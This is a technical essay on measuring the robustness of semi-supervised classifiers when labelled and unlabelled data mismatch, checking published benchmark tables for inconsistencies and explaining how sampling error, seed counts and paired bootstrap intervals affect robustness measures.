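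The correlation also does not measure how high accuracy is, so that has to be reported separately. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of UDA, which trains a network to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy, rose from 0.380 to 0.396 as He and colleagues added images from unseen classes. Its correlation over the six evenly spaced levels is +0.896, its slope is +0.015, and its accuracy fell at only one of the six steps between the seven levels tested. By all of these measures, UDA appears to benefit from the added images, but even its best accuracy was 0.026 below that of training on the labels alone.

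## Reading published benchmark tables

A published table usually gives a few summary numbers for each method and leaves out the accuracy curve, but a reader can still check the numbers against each other. For example, worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the area, and total movement can't be smaller than the fall from clean to worst-case accuracy. Checks like these reveal errors in the 2024 benchmark and in later papers.

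### The 2024 benchmark

Jia and colleagues tested 20 semi-supervised methods: six older statistical methods, ten that train neural networks, and four neural-network methods designed to cope with mismatched data. Of the nine datasets, three are tabular (iris, wine and letter), three contain images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Image-CLEF) and three contain text (IMDB film reviews, Amazon reviews and AG News). Each curve has six levels, with three random seeds per level.

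The benchmark covers three kinds of mismatch between labelled and unlabelled data: different distributions, missing features and different label spaces (unseen classes). The statistical methods ran only on tabular data, and only nine of the 14 neural-network methods ran on text.

### Reading one table

These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 when the unlabelled images include unseen classes. The labelled data were 20 images from each seen class.

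| Method | Clean accuracy | Area | Worst case | Variation, as printed | Variation stability, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 | – | – |
| MTCF | 0.798 | 0.747 | 0.681 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| FreeMatch | 0.815 | 0.733 | 0.640 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| SoftMatch | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.601 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| FixMatch | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.479 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Fix-A-Step | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.517 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
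| UASD | 0.641 | 0.644 | 0.641 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The row for labels alone is the most useful to read first. SoftMatch beats labels alone by 0.163 on clean data and by 0.080 on average, but falls 0.042 below in the worst case. FixMatch also beats labels alone on clean data, but its average is lower, so a team that doesn't know its level of mismatch would do better to ignore the unlabelled images than to use FixMatch. UASD, one of the four methods designed for mismatched data, is very steady but gains almost nothing from the unlabelled images.

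Jia and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy disagrees with the other measures. Across the 14 semi-supervised methods in their CIFAR-10 table, clean accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.17 with worst-case accuracy and +0.87 with the area. The table therefore supports their conclusion for the worst case but not for the average, to which clean accuracy is a fairly good guide, with FixMatch as the main exception.

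The accuracies also depend heavily on the set-up. LAMDA-SSL, the software toolkit that the benchmark used, lists an accuracy of 95.3% for FixMatch on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels and a different network. The 0.705 in the table is FixMatch's accuracy with very few labels and is not the highest it can reach.

### Checking the entries against the definitions

The variation column gives the average change per step, not the total. For example, SoftMatch's accuracy fell by 0.205 over five steps, so the column lists 0.041.

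Variation stability has a similar problem. The LAMDA-SSL overview includes no code for the robustness measures, but its tables contain enough information to work out the calculation. With unseen classes in the iris data, Fix-A-Step had a clean accuracy of 1.000, a worst-case accuracy of 0.985, a correlation of −0.655 and an area of 0.998. The correlation means that only the first or last accuracy differed from the rest, and the area shows that it was the last. The five changes in accuracy are therefore 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.015.

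The measure is defined as the variance of the slopes, which is 0.0009 here. The printed value is 0.006, which is the standard deviation of these steps, so the tables appear to give that instead.

With six evenly spaced levels, multiplying the printed variation by 5 gives the total movement. Squaring the printed variation stability and multiplying by 25 gives the variance of the slopes. SoftMatch has a total movement of 0.205 and a slope variance of about 0.011. The conversion does not change which method is steadier, but it changes the size of the differences. For example, Fix-A-Step's printed variation stability is four times FreeMatch's, while its slope variance is 16 times as large.

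The printed versions also make it less surprising that the two variation measures agree. One column is the average step size and the other is the standard deviation of the steps, so both have the same unit and their values are often close.

The two columns are close enough that a mix-up is hard to notice. In four rows, the fall from clean to worst-case accuracy is clearly more than five times the printed variation, which is impossible. These rows are for ICT, FixMatch and SoftMatch on CIFAR-100 with grey images, and FlexMatch on AG News with unseen classes. ICT's accuracy, for example, fell by 0.061, but its printed variation of 0.006 allows a total movement of only about 0.03. Swapping the two columns makes all four rows consistent, so the numbers were probably printed in the wrong order.

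The letter dataset also has identical rows in the tables for missing features and for unseen classes. The results for XGBoost, the labels-alone baseline and all six statistical methods match to three decimal places. The two experiments are different, and the unseen-class test uses only half of the 26 letters, so at least one of the rows must be a copy.

The copied rows affect one of the benchmark's main findings, that statistical methods often beat neural networks on tabular data. With missing features, the best statistical method has an area of 0.696 and the best neural-network method 0.552, an apparent lead of 0.144. If the copied rows belong to the unseen-class test, where the best neural-network method has an area of 0.649, the lead is only 0.047, and the missing-feature comparison has no valid statistical results.

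### Which kind of mismatch does the most harm?

Jia and colleagues averaged the gaps between clean and expected accuracy (σE) and between clean and worst-case accuracy (σW) for each kind of mismatch. They concluded that missing features and unseen classes do more harm than a different distribution. The next table gives their averages, then averages recalculated from the printed rows for all datasets, and then for iris, wine and letter only. Each cell gives σE, then σW.

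| Mismatch | As published | All printed rows | Iris, wine and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 0.015, 0.028 | 0.017, 0.029 | 0.023, 0.039 |
| Features | 0.019, 0.039 | 0.030, 0.059 | 0.032, 0.054 |
| Label space | 0.020, 0.044 | 0.027, 0.061 | 0.024, 0.051 |

The published averages do not match the rows they summarize, and the reason is unclear. Distribution mismatch still ranks last in the recalculated averages, but missing features now score slightly worse than unseen classes on σE.

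The choice of datasets explains part of the ranking. More than half of the rows for distribution mismatch come from Image-CLEF, where most methods barely changed, and the other two kinds of mismatch have no Image-CLEF results. On the three tabular datasets common to all three tests, σE is almost the same for distribution mismatch and unseen classes. On the letter dataset alone, distribution mismatch does the most harm by both measures, with average gaps of 0.052 and 0.076. The copied rows make the letter comparison less certain, but the neural-network methods show the same pattern without them.

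More seriously, level 1 represents different amounts of damage in different tests. In the tabular tests of missing features, every column is gone at level 1. Jia and colleagues fill the gaps with the average of the labelled data, so all the unlabelled rows become identical and contain no information. For AG News, every unlabelled text has lost half its words. For photographs, all the unlabelled images are grey, although a person could still recognise most of them. In the Image-CLEF tests, all the unlabelled photographs come from another collection but show the same classes.

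The averages therefore apply only to the particular tests the benchmark used. They do not show that one kind of mismatch is worse in general, because a photograph collection less like the training data or a milder loss of columns could reverse the order.

It also matters how easily a user can fix the problem. Guo and colleagues point out that missing features are much easier to detect than unseen classes, because detecting them does not require labels. For example, a short program can remove every grey image from a pool, but removing every dog requires a classifier that recognises dogs.

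The benchmark also averages the gaps by method. FixMatch has a σE of 0.065 and a σW of 0.164, compared with 0.020 and 0.066 for UDA. Jia and colleagues suggest that FixMatch and related methods do poorly because they train only on confident guesses, which may concentrate the unlabelled data too narrowly, whereas UDA also applies a threshold to the labelled data. Two of the four methods designed for mismatched data, MTCF and Fix-A-Step, are among the least robust by these averages.

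Jia and colleagues write that SSGMM, a statistical method that assumes each class has a bell-shaped distribution, is the least robust of all, but SoftMatch, FixMatch and FreeMatch all have worse averages in their table. SSGMM's two averages are 0.062 and 0.120, for example, while SoftMatch's are 0.067 and 0.154. SSGMM is the worst only among the statistical methods. Those were tested only on tabular data, so even a correct ranking would partly reflect which datasets each method was tested on.

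Another check is to compare σE with σW, as UASD's averages of 0.003 and 0.002 illustrate. An average loss cannot exceed the greatest loss, so if σE is larger than σW, accuracy sometimes rose above its clean value and σE includes those gains as losses.

### When the useful data stay the same

He and colleagues kept the useful images constant, unlike the 2024 benchmark, and most methods still became less accurate. The regression slope was negative for 13 of 15 methods on CIFAR-10 and 13 of 14 on CIFAR-100, although several of the CIFAR-100 declines were tiny.

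Using a slope cut-off of −0.020, He and colleagues count Pseudo Label, ICT, UASD and CAFA as robust on both datasets. The methods with the steepest slopes on CIFAR-10 are FreeMatch (−0.287), FixMatch (−0.223) and OpenMatch (−0.211), which adds a detector for unseen classes to FixMatch. He and colleagues attribute FixMatch's poor robustness to its fixed confidence threshold and say that its successors' adjustable thresholds or weights improve robustness. The CIFAR-100 slopes fit this explanation (−0.088 for FreeMatch and −0.244 for FixMatch), but on CIFAR-10 FreeMatch declined more steeply than FixMatch.

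The paper's abstract emphasises that unseen classes are not always harmful and can even help. The clearest example is FixMatch on CIFAR-10, which scored 0.612 with no stray images and 0.710 with 5,000 pictures of trucks added. However, 0.612 is slightly below the accuracy from training on labels alone, so FixMatch was already doing unusually badly without the trucks. With 5,000 stray images from all five unseen classes, it scored only 0.547.

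If losing useful images caused most of the decline in the earlier benchmark, the declines should be much smaller in the new experiment. The table gives the fall from clean to worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ten of the 13 methods that appear in both papers.

| Method | Useful images replaced (Jia et al.) | Useful images constant (He et al.) |
|---|---|---|
| Fix-A-Step | 0.240 | 0.153 |
| FixMatch | 0.226 | 0.247 |
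| SoftMatch | 0.205 | 0.157 |
| FlexMatch | 0.192 | 0.132 |
| FreeMatch | 0.175 | 0.320 |
| UDA | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| MTCF | 0.117 | 0.080 |
| VAT | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Pseudo Label | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| ICT | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell less when the useful images stayed constant, but the average fall over all 13 shrank only from 0.112 to 0.102. This suggests the stray images themselves did harm.

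The comparison is rough, though, because other things differed between the papers. Training on labels alone scored 0.643 in one and 0.617 in the other. FreeMatch's level 1 results are especially odd. It scored 0.640 in the 2024 benchmark, where it had no useful unlabelled images, but 0.440 in the later experiment, where it still had them. Extra useful images are unlikely to lower accuracy by 0.2, so some other difference in the data or training is probably responsible. Comparing methods within each paper is safer than comparing accuracies across the two.

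The global magnitude from He and colleagues needs the same care as the benchmark's variation, because the published values are sums, so they grow with the number of levels tested. FixMatch's 0.386, for example, is a total over seven levels, with an average distance of 0.055 per level.

This affects their comparison of which property of the stray images matters most. Averaged over 14 methods, the global magnitude was 0.170 when they varied the number of images, 0.097 for the number of classes, 0.081 for which class the images came from, and 0.040 for how unevenly the images were spread over the classes. But the number of images had seven levels and the other factors had five. Dividing by the number of levels gives 0.024, 0.019, 0.016 and 0.008. The order is the same, but the figure for the number of images is now only about 25% higher than the figure for the number of classes, instead of 75%.

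The test of the number of classes is also confounded. He et al. always took the last classes in the list, so "one class" meant trucks and "two classes" meant ships and trucks. FixMatch's accuracy fell from 0.710 with one class to 0.441 with four, but the kinds of object changed along with the number of classes. Testing several sets of classes of each size would separate the two effects.

### A later paper that uses the same measures

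*USE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the five measures of He and colleagues to a filter for unlabelled data called uncertainty structure estimation. The filter trains a classifier on the labelled examples, then calculates the entropy of its prediction for each unlabelled example. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The filter discards examples with entropy above the point where scores become rarer than they would be under a flat distribution.

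They tested it with six semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-100, using stray images from Tiny ImageNet, which resembles CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They kept the number of useful images at 50,000 and defined the level as the share of stray images in the pool, which went up to 0.8.

With 1,000 labels, the filter raised average accuracy for every method and both kinds of stray image. With 200 labels, it did so in nine of twelve cases. The largest gain was for MixMatch with house numbers, from 0.543 to 0.660. FixMatch, FlexMatch and UDA, which already ignore uncertain examples, became slightly less accurate on average with house numbers and 200 labels, although one passage in the paper describes an improvement for all methods. On Yelp reviews, average accuracy changed by at most about 0.007.

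The robustness measures are harder to interpret. These are FixMatch's accuracies with 1,000 labels and stray images from Tiny ImageNet:

| FixMatch | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.794 | 0.849 | 0.843 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| With the filter | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.826 |

The filter improves FixMatch's accuracy at every level, yet FixMatch scores better without it on four of the five measures. Its slope is +0.010 without the filter and −0.031 with it. The best and worst changes between neighbouring levels and the share of steps where accuracy does not fall are also better without the filter. Only global magnitude is better with the filter.

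The cause is the low clean accuracy without the filter, which makes accuracy appear to improve greatly at the next level. If level 0 is left out, the slopes are −0.062 without the filter and −0.042 with it, so the filter looks more robust. The low starting point is probably not a single unlucky result, because Chen and colleagues separately list a similar clean accuracy, 0.799, for the house-number experiment. It is unclear why accuracy should rise so much when a fifth of the images are stray.

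Chen and colleagues conclude from the measures that the filter makes the overall decline steeper when there are 1,000 labels. This correctly describes the fitted lines, but it would be a poor reason to reject the filter, since FixMatch is more accurate with it at every level.

Global magnitude measures distance from the mean, so lower is better, but the paper's discussion also wrongly describes an increase as better protection of worst-case accuracy. In the experiments with 1,000 labels and Tiny ImageNet, the filter lowered average global magnitude over the six methods from 0.069 to 0.042, which is a real improvement despite the incorrect explanation. For FixMatch on Yelp reviews mixed with news articles, the text reports a rise in global magnitude from 0.0105 to 0.0305. Those figures come from the neighbouring column, which gives the best change between levels. Global magnitude fell from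 0.0144 to 0.0105.

A wrong baseline could mislead readers even more. The detailed table for 1,000 labels lists the accuracy of training on labels alone as 0.647, which is the figure for 200 labels. The paper's main table gives the correct figure, 0.801. The wrong baseline makes every method appear to gain a great deal from unlabelled data, but MixMatch without the filter is worse on average than training on labels alone for both kinds of stray image.

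Readers can find these errors because the paper also prints the accuracy at each level. TabFSBench (2025), a benchmark for tabular data whose features change, also reports performance gaps at each level. This takes more space than a single summary, but it lets readers recalculate the measures, see where a method fails and weight the levels for their own use. The main tables of the 2024 benchmark do not allow this. They show that SoftMatch averages 0.723 when all levels are equally likely, but a team that expects mostly mild mismatch cannot work out its own expected accuracy from them.

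## Sampling error, choosing measures and reporting them

Every accuracy on a robustness curve is an estimate, and repeating the experiment would give slightly different numbers. This random error affects some summaries much more than others. Averaging cancels most of it, but the minimum tends to select a level where the error lowered the measured accuracy, and total movement adds up every random rise and fall along the curve.

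### What noise does to a flat curve

Suppose a method's true accuracy is 0.60 at every level, and each measured accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error (its typical size) of 0.01. The table shows the true value of each measure and its average estimate over many repeats of the experiment, with six levels and with eleven.

| Measure | True value | Average result, six levels | Average result, eleven levels |
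|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Regression slope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.584 |
| Gap between clean and worst case | 0 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Expected variation magnitude | 0 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Variation stability | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.0198 |
| Share of non-falling steps | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Size of the correlation, ignoring its sign | undefined | 0.38 | 0.26 |

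The area and the slope are unbiased, since errors above and below the truth cancel. The area is also more precise than any single point, with a standard error of about 0.004. Dividing the area by clean accuracy to get retained accuracy loses much of that precision, because clean accuracy is a single point. The standard error rises from 0.7% of the area to about 1.65% of the retained accuracy.

The minimum is too low because the lowest of six normal errors is on average 1.27 standard errors below zero. Total movement is too high because it ignores the signs of the changes. With a standard error of 0.01, the difference between two neighbouring points has an average size of 2 × 0.01/√π, or 0.0113, and five such steps add up to 0.056. Adding levels without adding runs per level makes both biases worse.

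The bias in total movement is greatest for the steadiest methods. If FreeMatch's measured accuracies were its true ones, errors of this size would raise its average total movement only from 0.320 to about 0.329, because most of its steps are much larger than the errors. Sampling error therefore makes steady and unsteady methods look more alike than they are.

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the part of the error that comes from training, and also halves that part's contribution to the biases in the minimum and total movement. The evaluator can also reduce the bias in the minimum with less training, by using the first runs only to find the worst level, then training new models at that level and reporting the new models' accuracy. In the flat example, the new runs would average 0.600.

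Researchers who compare a model's performance across groups of people have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the differences between groups come out too large because they don't account for the uncertainty in each group's score. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) corrects the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error and replacing a negative result with zero. The same correction works for the variance of accuracy across levels. Total movement has no equally simple correction, but an evaluator can simulate flat curves with the estimated errors and count how often their total movement is as large as the real curve's.

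The result also depends on whether runs are averaged before or after taking the minimum. Jia and colleagues average three runs at each level and then take the minimum. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which looks for the worst-served group of people, instead finds the worst group in each run and averages those results. On the flat curve with three runs per level, taking the minimum first gives 0.578 instead of 0.587, because single runs are noisier than their mean. A paper should state which order it used.

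Correlations based on so few points need particular caution. With six levels, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, assuming independent, normal errors of equal size. FreeMatch (−0.951) and MTCF (−0.970) easily exceed this threshold, but ICT (+0.603) does not. About one truly flat curve in five would produce a correlation at least as strong as ICT's. Among twenty methods with truly flat curves, an average of one would exceed the threshold by chance.

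### Three sources of error

The flat example treats the errors at different levels as independent, but real errors are partly shared. He et al. tested on five CIFAR-10 classes, with 5,000 test images in total, which gives a standard error of about 0.007 for an accuracy of 0.62. Yet ICT's total movement was only 0.007, which is what a flat curve would show if the independent error at each level were about 0.001. The movement was probably this small because every level used the same test images, so an unusually easy set would raise the whole curve and hardly change its shape.

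The choice of test examples is the first source of error, and repeated training cannot reveal it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Each model could repeat its own answers on every run, so repeat runs would show no variation. But another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since each score has a standard deviation of about 5 questions.

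The second source is the training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Most of the variation in test-set accuracy came from which borderline images each network got right.

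True accuracy varied more between seeds under distribution shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated its standard deviation at 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Errors are therefore likely to be larger at the shifted end of a curve, where the minimum often lies.

Later results also suggest that seeds can matter a great deal. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeated fine-tuning of a language model produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points over ten seeds for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. An earlier study had found 0.1 points for ordinary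 ImageNet accuracy, so an evaluator cannot assume that a robustness measure is as stable as accuracy.

The third source is the draw of shifted or mislabelled data. Two random choices of which 20% of labels to corrupt can harm a classifier by different amounts. Changing the seed does not always change this draw. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), for example, five seeds changed the starting weights and the order of the data, but all five runs used the same dataset. Intervals from such runs include the variation between training runs on that dataset but not the variation between datasets.

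For test examples and seeds, the variance of a mean accuracy has three parts:

variance = S/n + X/m + I/(nm)

Here n is the number of seeds and m is the number of test examples. S is the variance between seeds, X is the variance in difficulty between examples, and I is the variance from particular seeds doing well on particular examples. More seeds reduce the S and I terms but leave X/m unchanged. Repeated draws of the corrupted data would add a similar term, divided by the number of draws.

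Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used this kind of breakdown to plan experiments with software agents in small mazes, where the maze maps served as the test examples. If an evaluator can use only one draw of corrupted data per seed, a new draw for each seed is better than the same draw for all seeds. The resulting intervals include variation from both the seeds and the draws, although they cannot separate the two.

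### A paired bootstrap for the whole curve

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results an evaluator already has and recalculating the quantity of interest. It draws results at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test examples together and extends naturally to robustness curves.

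The evaluator first records whether each prediction was right (1) or wrong (0) for every method, level, seed and test example. Two methods, six levels, ten seeds and 5,000 images give 600,000 such entries. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 test images with replacement. Use this draw for both methods, all levels and all seeds. If the levels are corrupted versions of the same photographs, keep all versions of a photograph together.
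2. Draw ten seeds with replacement, and use the same draw for both methods.
3. For each method and level, average the entries for the drawn images and seeds. This gives two complete new curves.
4. Calculate every measure on both curves, and subtract one method's value from the other's.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Sort the differences for each measure. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

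Using the same draws for both methods makes the comparison paired. An easy set of images helps both methods, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. Pairing by seed makes sense only when a seed gives both methods the same starting weights or labelled examples. Otherwise, the evaluator should draw seeds separately for each method. Likewise, when one trained classifier is tested at every level, its results must stay together in each draw, but separately trained models that share nothing need separate draws.

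Resampling only one source of variation can make a difference look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a language model, using 25 seeds for each and 60 occupations as test cases. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

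Their proof covers averages over large numbers of seeds and examples, so it supports intervals for the area and expected accuracy. It does not cover the minimum or total movement, for which the bootstrap adds noise to an already noisy curve. With many seeds, resampled versions of the flat curve would average about 0.582 for the minimum and about 0.080 for total movement, even further from the truth than the original estimates. An interval for one method's total movement could never include zero. Intervals for the difference between two methods are safer if their curves have similar shapes and errors, because the biases partly cancel.

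Other kinds of bootstrap interval do not reliably correct this bias. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds on 24 tasks with 19 models each. The "basic" bootstrap was usually the least reliable, although it reflects the interval around the estimate, which might seem to correct such a bias. BCa, a more elaborate version, often worked well but failed badly for medians. For a minimum or total movement, it is best to test the chosen interval on simulated curves whose true values are known.

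### Why three seeds are few

A bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of runs. With three seeds, one resample in 27 contains only the lowest result, repeated three times, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. If training is the only source of error, the interval for a mean difference is therefore the range of the three observed differences. That range misses the true median difference one time in four.

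The standard alternative, a t-interval, accounts for the small number of runs but is very wide as a result. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) gives the multiplier for three paired seeds as 4.303, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of s, the interval extends 2.48s either side of the mean with three seeds, half that (1.24s) with five, and 0.72s with ten.

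*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) shows how wide such intervals can be. Two versions of an image recogniser had mean accuracies of 85.13% and 85.17% over three seeds, and the interval for their difference ran from −1.79 to +1.72 percentage points. Pairing the results by seed widened the interval. The differences varied more than the versions' separate spreads would suggest, so seeds that were good for one version tended to be bad for the other, though with three seeds this may well be chance.

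A sign test can give the probability that either of two methods would win under every seed if both were equally likely to win each time. With three seeds, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, however large the differences are. Four seeds give 0.125 and five give 0.0625, so at least six are needed for a p-value below 0.05.

This limit explains the main result of Du (2025), *When +1% Is Not Enough*. Du counts a gain as an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and a test that randomly flips the signs of the differences gives a p-value below 0.05. With three seeds, no gain of 0.6 to 2 points on image and text datasets met both conditions, although an ordinary unpaired t-test gave a p-value as low as 0.003. But with three seeds, an exact version of the sign-flipping test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so even a gain of 50 points would have failed. Du expects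 the protocol to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but it would need at least six.

The number of seeds should depend on the smallest difference that matters. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate s. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level requires about 7.85 × (s/d)² seeds. If s is 0.02, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes eight seeds, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes 32. The formula assumes a large sample, so it slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when that number is small.

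Pooling runs across the levels of a curve gives a more precise estimate of the noise. With three runs at each of six levels, the estimate has 12 degrees of freedom instead of two, and the 95% t multiplier falls from 4.303 to 2.18. Pooling requires separately trained models at every level, with independent errors of similar size across levels. The assumption of similar size is doubtful if errors grow under shift.

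### Several inconsistencies at once

Testing every combination of three inconsistencies, such as stray classes, missing features and wrong labels, at six levels each requires 216 settings. A single method then needs 648 training runs with three seeds per setting, or 2,160 with ten. Jia and colleagues note that the work required grows exponentially with the number of inconsistencies, and they call the problem urgent and unresolved.

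The grid needs far fewer training runs when an inconsistency affects only the test inputs. If only two of the three inconsistencies affect training, it needs 36 × 3 = 108 training runs.

Even studies that vary one kind of corruption at a time can require many training runs. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues used three kinds of image corruption, three strengths and nine shares of corrupted training images, with ten runs of each combination, for 810 runs in all. The uncorrupted training set is the same for every kind and strength, so training on it ten times instead of 90 would save 80 runs.

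Coarser designs answer fewer questions but cost far less:

| Design for three inconsistencies | Settings | Runs with three seeds | Runs with ten seeds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six levels of each, all combinations | 216 | 648 | 2,160 | Cost |
| Three levels of each, all combinations | 27 | 81 | 270 | Only a rough idea of where accuracy collapses |
| Lowest and highest levels, all combinations | 8 | 24 | 80 | Nothing about the levels in between |
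| Six levels, one inconsistency at a time | 16 | 48 | 160 | No combinations |
| The same, plus all three at their highest | 17 | 51 | 170 | Cannot tell which combination does the harm |

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ways of telling which of a classifier's predictions are unreliable. They trained on 50, 100 or 200 examples and gave each feature value a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 of being replaced with a wrong one. They call this "label noise" in one passage, but the labels stayed correct. They drew new training and test sets seven times for each of the nine combinations of training size and noise level, or 63 draws per dataset.

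They plotted the full grid for one dataset, on student performance. There, the advantage of their robustness-based measures grew as training data became scarcer and noisier, and noise had the clearer effect. For all 14 datasets, they tabulated only the ordinary setting and the hardest one, with 50 examples and noise of 0.2. With one type of classifier, their best measure came first on six datasets in the ordinary setting and nine in the hardest. The two settings differ in both training set size and noise, so the tables alone cannot show which caused the change.

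Testing all combinations of low and high levels avoids this problem. Suppose accuracy is 0.80 on clean data, 0.75 with stray classes, 0.70 with wrong labels and 0.55 with both. If the separate losses of 0.05 and 0.10 simply added, accuracy with both would be 0.65, so the combination lowers accuracy by a further 0.10. This estimate uses all four accuracies, so if their errors are independent and each has a standard error of 0.01, the estimate has a standard error of 0.02.

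If only expected accuracy is needed, random sampling is more efficient than a grid. The evaluator draws settings in proportion to how likely they are in use and averages the results. If accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.10, fifty random settings give a standard error of about 0.014, whether there are three inconsistencies or ten. Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case because it can easily miss a rare combination.

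### Matching measures to decisions

A team that knows the conditions in which its classifier will be used should choose a method by expected accuracy, weighting each level of shift or noise by how often it is likely to occur. It should also repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of weights, since errors in the weights may matter more than sampling error. The area under the accuracy curve is a substitute only when equal weights are reasonable, and assigning different numbers to the levels can reverse its ranking of methods.

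Worst-case accuracy, with a margin for error, is the appropriate measure when a classifier must meet a minimum accuracy for safety. With a standard error of 0.01 and many runs, measured accuracy must be about 0.616 or higher to support a claim that true accuracy is above 0.60, because the one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 standard errors. A claim about all the tested levels requires every level to meet its own threshold.

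The accuracies should accompany any pass-or-fail verdict, because verdicts can be very noisy. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiments, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no judgement of whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred, because 76% of the judgement's variance between runs came from randomness in the evaluation.

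The best way to choose between two methods is to plot their difference at each level with an interval. For example, FreeMatch trails ICT by about 0.014 at levels 0.6 and 0.8. If each accuracy had an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error of each difference would also be about 0.014. The data would then show that the curves cross between levels 0.4 and 1, but not where.

The largest drop between neighbouring levels and the level where it begins are the most useful figures for early warning of a collapse. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator should treat the largest of five drops as real only if it exceeds about 0.036. FreeMatch's last drop, 0.165, is well above that. Testing extra levels around the drop helps to locate the breaking point, and testing somewhat beyond the expected conditions shows how close they are to it.

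| Measure | Question | What it ignores | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | How accurate is the method on average over the tested range? | Where it fails | Equal stretches of the scale matter equally |
| Expected accuracy | How accurate will it be on average in use? | Rare failures | The weights match real use |
| Worst-case accuracy | How low does accuracy go? | How likely that is | The test includes the worst conditions |
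| Retained accuracy | What share of clean accuracy remains? | How high accuracy is | Clean accuracy is well above chance |
| Expected variation magnitude | How much does accuracy move in total? | Direction and height | Noise is small compared with the steps |
| Variation stability | How evenly does accuracy change? | Direction, height and total change | The spacing is meaningful and noise is small |
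| Robust correlation coefficient | Does accuracy rise or fall steadily with the level? | Height and size of the change | A straight line fits well |
| Regression slope | How fast does accuracy change? | Height and sudden drops | A straight line fits well and the spacing is meaningful |
| Largest drop and its location | Where does the method break? | The rest of the curve | The levels are close enough to catch it |

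The evaluator should choose the main measure before seeing the results, because almost any method can look best on one of the nine measures available.

### A minimum report

A report that readers can check and reuse needs at least the following:

- **The curve:** the accuracy at every level in a table, with intervals, the number of seeds and test examples, and the sources of error that the intervals cover.
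- **The levels:** what levels 0 and 1 stand for, how the evaluator produced the levels in between, and what stayed constant.
- **Clean accuracy:** the result at level 0, so that readers can separate a weak method from a fragile one.
- **A baseline:** a simple alternative under the same conditions, such as training on the labelled data alone.
- **One average:** the area or expected accuracy, with its weights and the rule for joining the points.
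- **The worst case:** the lowest accuracy, the level where it occurred and the range tested.
- **The code:** the programs that build the levels and calculate the measures, along with a record of which predictions were right, because a paired bootstrap is impossible without one.
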